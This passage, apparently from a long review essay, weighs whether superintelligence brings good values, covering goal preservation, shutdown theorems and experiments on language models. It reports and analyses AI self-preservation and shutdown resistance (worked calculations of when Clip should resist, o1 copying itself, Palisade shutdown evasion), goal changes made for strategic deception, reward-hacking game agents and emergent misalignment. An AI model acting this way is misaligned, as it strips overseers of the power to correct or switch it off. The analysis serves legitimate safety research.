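His reply about AlphaGo+++ depends on what it means for a thought to be accessible. If it means that the AI can consider whether the thought is true, then all the moral thoughts on the list are accessible to a superintelligence. If it means that the AI can conclude that the thought is true, greater intelligence might make some of them less accessible, just as it makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström suggests that for an AI that cares only about Go, "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is false, because the killing makes no difference to its utility if it still wins the same number of games.

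This is too quick, because Müller and Cannon weren't asking whether killing people would hurt the AI's results at Go. Häggström also considers meanings of the words that don't depend on the AI's goal. The AI might agree, for example, that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering in the world, and reply that it cares about Go. This is a much better answer, and only the Tall Order would defeat it.

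So an agent that can reflect on a goal won't necessarily revise it. To find fault with a goal, an agent needs a standard that the goal fails to meet, and people usually have several. In one of Müller and Cannon's examples, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose because she also wants the child to enjoy the game. Someone who sees that ambition is ruining a marriage may give up the ambition because the marriage matters more. An agent with several conflicting goals, or with a standing wish to do whatever is most worthwhile, could revise its goals in much the same way. Clip has only one goal and no such wish, so however carefully it examined that goal, it could still find nothing wrong with it.

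Häggström suggests that our flexibility comes from not knowing clearly what we want. He compares the paperclip maker's determination to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, so they also want something else. Dung proposes instead that our true final goals are basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't quite right either, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause.

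Dung's other suggestion, that AI systems may differ from us, is more promising. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the rewards come from outside the system and don't depend on how well it reasons. Some programs have become very good at collecting points in video games by exploiting a flaw, for example by moving in circles forever. Becoming more skilful didn't lead them to pursue what their designers intended. These are narrow systems, however, and Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs.

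### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to keep its final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. This applies only to final goals, because a good planner changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns something useful. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goals may be more fundamental than surviving. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the same goals.

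He allows for four kinds of exception:

- **Social signalling.** An agent might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it. It could then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify this.
- **Social preferences.** Other agents may care what its goals are, and it may have reasons to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate, for example.
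- **Storage costs.** If part of its goals takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, it may be better off deleting that part.

People seem to change their final goals more readily than this. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who loves a child in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes having the new goal. In either case, an old goal explains the change. The third exception matters most for the hopeful argument. A machine that wanted to have whatever values are morally best could use its intelligence to improve its own, but someone would first have to give it that wish, or it would have to acquire it in training.

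Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. A critic in the online discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* illustrates this with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational, because she paints while she wants a blue wall and stops only once she no longer wants one.

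The critic objects that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then, and keeping that goal was a necessary means to getting one. Southan replies that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives this some support. It explains that, on one interpretation, someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become coherent again by dropping the end.

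Who is right about Marian matters less for predicting what a machine would do. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and says the argument doesn't predict how any agent will behave. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal will press the button, but one that cares only about satisfying whatever goal it has at each moment may not. Developers could in principle build either kind, so goal-content integrity depends partly on how an agent judges the future, not on intelligence alone.

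### Changing goals to influence others

Bostrom's exceptions for signalling and social preferences could be important. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that a rational AI should change its goals whenever it expects the change to leave it better off by its present goals. Such a change will usually help only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of what it wants.

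Clip could sometimes expect to make more paperclips by changing its goal than by keeping the goal and only behaving differently, because the change of goal can itself make others act differently. Suppose that Clip would make a million paperclips if its programmers left it running, but they are nervous and there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off. It can then expect to make 100,000. It could promise to look after the programmers, but they would realise that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. If it really came to care about them as much as about paperclips, and could prove it, it might make only 500,000 paperclips if left running, but the chance of being switched off might fall to 10%. It could then expect to make 450,000, so by its old standard it should change its goal.

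Häggström gives a more brutal example in his reply to Müller and Cannon. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and can read its goals. It offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the paperclip maker will adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maker accepts the new goal and stops caring about paperclips, because it works out that this will lead to more of them.

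These changes could make an AI more vengeful as well as kinder. It might come to enjoy revenge so that its threats are credible, or come to hate giving in to protect itself from blackmail. It might also not want to become honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they will only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attackers learn nothing from its announcements and always raid the fields. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 20, the honest AI loses 50 on average, compared with 20 for one that can lie.

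An agent that changes its goals also takes a risk, because it will judge the next change by its new goals. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each comes to value both products equally. Then a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. Peace would allow so many extra thumbtacks that both agree. The former paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked reasonable at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maker should have built in a safeguard at the start that allowed later changes only if they were also good by its original standard. But its partners would then have less reason to trust the change.

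An AI's final goals could therefore depend on its intelligence, since a more intelligent one would understand these opportunities better. If competition were so extreme that any AI that fell slightly behind would die, the survivors might all end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for their effect on other AIs. But an AI that was far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to make such changes, and any AI would usually do better by faking a change if it could get away with it. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AI. The analysis does suggest one way a machine could come to care about people without any moral insight, if it still needed them and they could check that the change was real.

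Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, every path ends at the goal that morality prescribes. There may also be a limited number of endpoints, some much better for us than others, in which case developers would need to give an AI initial goals that would drift towards a good one.

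### If moral insight counted against humanity

Even if all four premises are true, the hopeful conclusion follows only if the true morality would also favour keeping humans alive. Müller and Cannon, who doubt the case for existential risk, say that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might reach that conclusion. They don't endorse it, and they note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Dung says that if our extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

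Even if an AI discovered the same values we have, Sekatskaya doesn't expect it to keep upholding them if people used them to suppress its autonomy.

Häggström takes the clearest example of a morality that would be bad for humanity from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. A superintelligence that understood and acted on this would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient at producing pleasure, so it would convert us too. Many people would take this monstrous consequence as evidence that the theory is false. A superintelligence might agree, or it might dismiss our horror as a bias in favour of our own species.

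Bostrom considers a compromise in which the machine leaves the Milky Way to humans and other animals and turns the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium. About a hundred billion galaxies would remain for this purpose, so sparing ours would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. A machine certain of its moral theory would still count that as a loss.

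## Whether judgement has improved with capability in AI systems

Researchers can run experiments on language models, but not on imaginary systems such as Clip and the superintelligence that makes hedonium. Language models have become far more capable since 2023, so if intelligence brings good judgement, their judgement should have improved too. Chang observes that flattery and invented facts persist in much more capable models, which suggests that their judgement hasn't improved in every respect.

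A model could get better at choosing how to achieve a goal someone has given it, at reasoning about right and wrong, or at behaving decently. Researchers have tested all three, and the results differ considerably.

### Choosing good experiments

AI systems have improved most clearly at choosing how to reach a goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. Its eight open-ended tasks included selecting data for training a language model and making a model resist malicious requests. The model under test described an experiment but wrote no code. A separate coding agent ran the experiment and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single specialised chip.

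Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits, with the same coding agent and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. A model counted as twice as efficient if it reached the same score in half the computing time. On average, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released in 2026, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one task, so this average covers the other seven. GPT-4, released in 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the best human attempts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

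The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no completely new component, but the human experts hadn't invented one either.

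All of this is judgement about how to reach a given goal. Every task came with a numerical score, and the models never had to decide whether a problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop.

Choosing which problems to work on seems harder for models, and is certainly harder to test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. At first their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After discussion and the removal of weaker preferences, 92 pairs remained, on which the company estimates that researchers would agree 77% of the time. The best model agreed with the researchers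 on 60% of these. With so few pairs, that is only slightly better than guessing. Even in this test, the larger aim of making AI safer was already fixed.

Models have become much better at finding means to a given end, and on some research tasks they are better than experts. This should not surprise either side of the argument, since the skill would be as useful to Clip as to Guard.

### Reasoning about moral dilemmas

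*MOREBENCH* (2025) tests how well models reason about moral dilemmas, whichever side they choose. In one of its 1,000 scenarios, an AI that distributes medical supplies during a pandemic can give Covid tests away, which would help poor communities immediately, or charge a little for them and use the money to develop better tests.

Fifty-three experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario. One criterion for the Covid scenario is that the reasoning suggests practical steps the AI could take next. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage the reasoning, to +3, for something essential. Scores range from 0, for reasoning that meets every negative criterion and no positive one, to 100, for the reverse. Another language model does the scoring, based mainly on the reasoning that the tested model writes out before it answers.

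Fourteen models from 2025 scored 55 on average. They satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing one consideration against another. Their scores had little correlation (−0.25 to 0.22) with their results in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, or with how much users liked them. The largest model did not do best in any of the five model families compared, and in three of them the smallest did.

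These results probably depend too much on how the models display their reasoning to show that moral reasoning doesn't improve with capability. The researchers suggest that small models have to write out steps that large ones can take without writing them down, and a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36 for its reasoning but 74 for its final answers. Companies usually publish only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning, so the lower score may reflect a thin summary rather than poor reasoning. For final answers, the correlations with capability ranged from −0.12 to 0.43, so a moderate link is possible.

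The researchers also compared the quality of each model's reasoning with its moral inclinations. They used the model's choices in another test, made up of dilemmas, to infer how highly it ranks each of 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and freedom. None of these rankings had a statistically significant correlation with the quality of the reasoning. This seems to support the orthogonality thesis, since a model's skill at moral reasoning apparently did not predict its values.

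Fourteen models are too few to show that, however. In a sample this small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Better reasoners tended to rank the value of protection lower, contrary to the hopeful argument, but the strength of that correlation was 0.51, just below the threshold. Its true strength could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. If the true correlation for some value were 0.5, which is strong by the standards of psychology, a study of 14 models would miss it more than half the time.

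The sample is also effectively smaller than 14, because the models came from only five companies, and models from one company tend to share data and training methods. All five companies train their models to be helpful and harmless, so the models' values probably differ little. A narrow range lowers correlations, as it did for the university students in research on IQ and bias. Even a significant result would have been weak evidence, because the researchers calculated 32 correlations, and one or two of those would be likely to look significant by chance.

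In another experiment, they replaced a model's own reasoning with a human expert's argument for the opposite choice, then let the model answer. The three models they tested changed their choice between 81% and 92% of the time. When the expert's argument supported the model's original choice, the models switched less than 10% of the time. So the written reasoning influences what a model chooses, and whoever controls the reasoning can largely control the choice. But these dilemmas had good arguments on both sides, and a person with excellent judgement might also change their mind after hearing a good argument for the other side.

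### Whether models rank moral values consistently

Someone who weighs moral values against each other should be able to put them in some order. That requires transitive preferences, which the academic with the three contracts did not have.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five widely used models. They showed each model two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and asked which was morally worse. Each description described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, liberty or care for people's physical well-being. The test covered all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity, with every pair presented in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 complete sets of choices, for a total of 60.

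In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles could explain the model's choices, counting an option as chosen if the model gave it a probability of at least 50%. When Wasson and colleagues required at least 90%, only 8 sets fitted a ranking. The 36 sets are still far more than chance would produce, since only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking if a model tossed a coin for every pair.

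However, the rankings often depended on the order of the two descriptions, which has no bearing on which wrong is worse. Swapping the descriptions changed the ranking, or changed how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it second from last when the descriptions were swapped.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, as many earlier studies had done. On these averages, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people rank them. But for three of these four models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any single set, so researchers who reported only averages would have credited them with a stable, human-like order of values that they hadn't shown.

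Wasson and colleagues could only test models that answered without reasoning first, because they read each choice from the probability of the model's first word. Reasoning might make the choices steadier. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options. GPT-5.2 was much more decisive than the other models. It passed the stricter 90% test in 6 of its 12 sets, and no other model passed it in more than one, so consistency may improve as models do. But consistency doesn't show that a model has good values, since Clip would pass this test perfectly.

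### Whether errors become more coherent as models grow

The argument that a rational AI would see humanity as a threat assumes that a very capable machine would pursue its goal steadily. Current models might instead fail by being erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias and variance. Bias stays the same across attempts, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time, while variance changes between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

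Hägele and colleagues found that on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. In one family of models, the larger ones made more coherent errors than the smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as incoherent as the smaller models' or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

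Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has an error of 20 from bias and 20 from variance, and a larger model has 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Error-incoherence is 50% for the small model and 80% for the larger one, but the larger model is both more accurate and more predictable.

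In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the data from *The Hot Mess of AI*. They also point out that a perfectly coherent agent may give different answers when a question is ambiguous or when the agent has no preference about the outcome. When other researchers added a neutral option to some forced choices, the model GPT-4o took it every time.

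Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that were clear and that nobody should be indifferent to. In one, a user who has had four beers in two hours asks whether it is fine to drive home. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and counted the incompatible positions it took. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones, took an average of 1.06 positions per question. The researchers don't claim that these models are coherent in general, since the test counts only glaring contradictions. But the result suggests that part of the incoherence measured in other studies comes from the questions those studies asked.

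Neither result rules out a coherent machine with a bad goal. Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks with a clear right answer, where training hadn't rewarded the wrong thing. They acknowledge that when training does reward the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error could make up most of it as models improve. People who worry about paperclip makers have that situation in mind.

### The values that models state and the values they act on

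Studies of models' preferences also conflict. According to Graham and colleagues, one group found that larger models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a consistent set of preferences better. Another found that models that pick A over B often fail to pick an improved version of A over B, however capable they are. A third found that the preferences models state don't predict how they behave on real tasks.

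This last finding matters most here, because ChatGPT egged on people with psychosis even though it condemned doing so. Questionnaires mostly measure what models say. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models and 35 people rank the same 140 moral statements by priority. They found that a model can resemble people closely overall and still differ from them in particular areas. They also caution that such a ranking doesn't fully show how a model will behave.

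Researchers can study the link between values and intelligence by changing a model's values and seeing what happens to its abilities. Jan Betley and colleagues did this almost by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave it some extra training) on a small set of examples of computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on subjects unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it by training models on bad medical or financial advice, and on examples of cheating on harmless tasks.

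Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight freely downloadable models on 13 sets of examples. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, on subjects the examples didn't cover. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the greatest increase possible. If a model behaved badly 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5.

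Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, and most models scored between 0.2 and 0.31. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same questions with good answers, the scores stayed near zero, so the bad examples raised the scores, not fine-tuning itself. The original method, training on insecure code, had a weaker effect on these models than on GPT-4o. After that training, they gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, although they discriminated more.

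The models mostly kept their abilities. On tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, six of the eight changed by less than two percentage points on average, while Ministral lost nearly seven points and Gemma 3 4B nearly six. Graham and colleagues found a larger loss when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code: its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%. Another version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on harmless facts that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, came to speak as Hitler but still solved 95% of the problems.

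These results give some support to the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. A little training can make a model's expressed values much worse while leaving most of its intelligence intact, so models at this level of ability don't need good values to be skilled. But the results don't show that a superintelligence could have bad values, because intelligence might bring good values only above a threshold that these models haven't reached.

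The altered models are also poor examples of a coherent agent with a bad goal, such as Clip, because they mix villainy, ordinary helpfulness and nonsense. When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. The Hitler model was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Domingues and colleagues found that all eight of their models gave fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning. For Qwen3 8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points.

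Emergent misalignment also suggests that, under current training, a model's values don't vary independently of each other, which fits the orthogonality thesis less neatly. Teaching a model to write insecure code brought out many other bad behaviours. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona the model had already learned from human writing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. If bad behaviours arrive together, good ones may too, so training a model to be honest in one area could help make it honest in others.

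### Whether newer models behave better

These experiments give some support to Heylighen's point that models absorb values from human writing. Capable models give steady and mostly decent answers to clear moral questions. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, were the hardest to corrupt. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models research tasks that did not ask about their values, and an audit found no cheating in the final submissions of four of the most capable recent models, though the tasks and instructions were designed to discourage it. If this pattern continued, a defender of the hopeful argument could say that capability and good conduct are improving together.

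Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8 27B barely changed because of its unusual design, and their fine-tuning altered only part of it. Gemma 4 31B resisted most kinds of bad behaviour but became considerably more deceptive, scoring 0.43 for deception.

A more serious difficulty is that developers have also put more work into training newer models to behave well, so either that training or greater capability could explain better conduct. Comparing models of different sizes from one generation avoids much of this problem, because their training is likely to be more alike. Qwen3 8B and the much more capable Qwen3 32B scored 0.24 and 0.20 for susceptibility to bad training, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B both scored 0.22. Two pairs of models are too few to be conclusive, but they provide little evidence that capability by itself protects a model's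 values.

If developers' training explains the improvement, that is good news about the systems companies now sell, and it makes the next one less likely to behave like Clip. It would not rule out a system like Clip, because the good conduct would come from what developers rewarded. Emergent misalignment shows that a capable model can have much worse values, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a model. Betley and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of examples of bad code, which a careful developer would try to keep out of the training data.

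## Why a rational agent would avoid being switched off, and when it would not

A developer who found that a model had picked up bad values would probably want to switch it off and retrain it. If Hinton is right about survival, a sufficiently intelligent system would have a reason to prevent this, even if it had no fear of dying, because it would see that it could achieve more of its goals by staying on.

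### From wanting something to wanting to stay on

Bostrom derives self-preservation from very little:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent could do things later that would make it more likely to achieve the goal.
3. It can do them only if it is still operating.
4. So it has a reason to keep operating, even if it places no value on its own survival.

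This shows only that the agent has a reason to stay on, which other reasons may outweigh. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, staying on could be useful to an agent even if resisting shutdown would be a bad plan.

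Suppose Clip's owners intend to switch it off. If it stayed on, it would make another 1,000,000 paperclips. If it lets them switch it off, their staff will make 200,000. Resisting would use steel and effort worth 50,000 paperclips, and if it failed, the owners would scrap the factory and nobody would make any more. With a 30% chance of success, Clip can expect 0.3 × 1,000,000 − 50,000 = 250,000 paperclips from resisting, which is more than 200,000, so it resists. With a 20% chance, it can expect only 150,000, so it lets them switch it off. The two options are equally good at 25%.

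In general, resisting is worthwhile only if the chance of success multiplied by the gain from staying on is greater than what the agent loses by resisting whatever the outcome, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the extra loss from failing. A more intelligent agent would probably be more likely to succeed. Clip could therefore cooperate for years and then start to resist once it became more intelligent, without any change in its goal.

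The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a related theorem, which Thorstad (2026) examines in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely. Under six assumptions, including that the agent has transitive preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Another of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the consequences of how it treats the button, not about the treatment itself. In this model the agent therefore has no objection to tampering as such, and even a slight preference for staying on is enough to make it try to prevent the pressing.

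### When the argument fails

An agent has little reason to resist being switched off if its goal is nearly complete. If Clip wanted only to fill an order and had 500 paperclips left to make, it wouldn't give up the equivalent of 50,000 to stay on. But an agent may never be certain that it has finished. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, retell Bostrom's story of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can't be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model doing this. Still, a goal with an end point makes an agent safe to switch off only if the agent is satisfied with being nearly certain that it has finished.

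An agent also has less reason to resist if something else will carry on its work. Suppose a newer machine would make 900,000 paperclips in Clip's place, and the owners would install it even if Clip resisted and failed. With a 30% chance of success, Clip could expect 0.3 × 1,000,000 + 0.7 × 900,000 − 50,000 = 880,000 paperclips from resisting, which is fewer than the 900,000 it could expect from accepting its replacement. But Clip would have to trust the owners about what the new machine is for.

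The argument can also fail because of what the agent values. Suppose an agent called Guard values human lives and is running a flood-defence project. It expects the project to save 50 people but thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault that would kill 1,000. It therefore expects to save a net 50 − 10 = 40 lives, so it continues. Then its engineers urgently ask it to shut down. Guard takes this as a sign that they have seen something it missed, and raises its estimate of the chance of a fault to 20%. It now expects a net loss of 150 lives, so it shuts down. Thorstad argues that many agents would react like this, because a request from people to stop is good evidence that something is wrong.

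This works only if Guard respects the engineers' judgement. If it thought they usually panicked over nothing, it might raise its estimate of the chance of a fault to just 2%, still expect to save 30 lives, and carry on. So a machine that cares about people could resist them for what it believes is their own good. Clip wouldn't react to the warning unless the fault threatened its paperclips.

An agent might also value complying with such requests as an end in itself. Thorstad compares this to walking a dog that picks up something disgusting. The dog wants to eat it, but when Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather obey. An agent like this doesn't satisfy Thornley's assumption about the button, because it cares how it responds to a request. Researchers call an agent that accepts correction "corrigible".

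Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents to do everything we want, or specifically to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of complete obedience without causing a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. He is right that disobedience need not be catastrophic, but people have bred dogs to be tame for thousands of years, and we have much less experience with AI.

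Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up a great deal whenever a longer run would be useful, since it would still choose at random if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely other agents are to resist being switched off.

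### What survival means for software

People have one body each, and most want to stay alive for its own sake. Switching off a program could mean several things. If Clip's owners end one run and can start another tomorrow, Clip loses a day's production. If they delete one of a thousand identical copies, the others continue and Clip loses perhaps a thousandth of its production. Only deleting every copy would stop its work altogether.

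Retraining would leave the program running, perhaps on the same computer, but with a different goal. By Clip's standard this could be worse than deletion, because the retrained system might use the steel to build hospitals. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it may be better to tell software agents apart by their final values than by their bodies, memories or abilities.

An agent that has only one copy has a reason to make more. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews a 2024 test by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's model o1 had a strongly worded goal and came across messages indicating that its operators would soon replace it. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs. The researchers designed the test to find out whether the model could produce such a plan, not how often it would try to copy itself in ordinary use.

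### Gallow's criticism

Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for almost any final goal. Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome gets a number for how much Sia wants it. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect a higher number for one outcome than for another, and that knowing some of the numbers doesn't help us predict the rest. He proves that, for any two actions, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options are to accept shutdown or resist it, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

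When Sia has more than two options or a series of decisions to make, Gallow finds three tendencies. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep her present desires, and to choose options that leave her more choices later. Suppose that on each of ten days she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If she is equally likely to want any of the ten prizes most, the first is her favourite 10% of the time, so there is a 90% chance she waits.

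Gallow warns that preferring further choices isn't the same as preferring to survive. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but that it doesn't show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

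In the roulette example, however, the safe option ends Sia's choices, whereas in ordinary life shutdown usually does. Suppose Sia can accept shutdown or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one she wants most, there is a 90% chance that she will want to stay on. Gallow acknowledges that the two preferences may coincide in particular decisions, and shutdown seems to be one of the clearest cases. The 90% figure leaves out the drawbacks and risks of resisting.

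A better reply is that random desires are a poor model of the goals people would build into a machine. On Gallow's assumptions, Sia's desire for a world with 1,000 paperclips is no evidence about whether she wants one with 1,001. Most such desires have no pattern and give her nothing in particular to work towards. Developers train AI systems to finish projects, win games and solve problems, and staying on usually helps with these. But this reply implies that self-preservation depends partly on what developers train for, and they could also train a system to accept shutdown. Gallow himself concludes that we need to investigate what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

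Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have made it perform perfectly in training. They imagined the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or move to other states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. If the agent is patient enough, they could turn any set of rewards that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on by swapping two of the rewards. When there are many states it can revisit, staying on becomes much more likely. Thorstad objects to the assumption because the same reasoning implies that an AI that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more than 50% likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone. Current systems apply what they learn to new cases much better than that.

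### Shutdown in the middle of a task

These disputes concern imaginary agents, but researchers have also tested how real language models respond to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Chin reports that in the first trials, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models almost always complied.

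When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) cites rates of up to 97% from Palisade's trials, even under explicit instructions not to interfere. The results evidently depend heavily on how the researchers give the instructions.

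Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less dramatic explanation. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and found that it was trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main goal. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did o3 and a related model, o4-mini. The models also complied when asked to shut down only after finishing the problems.

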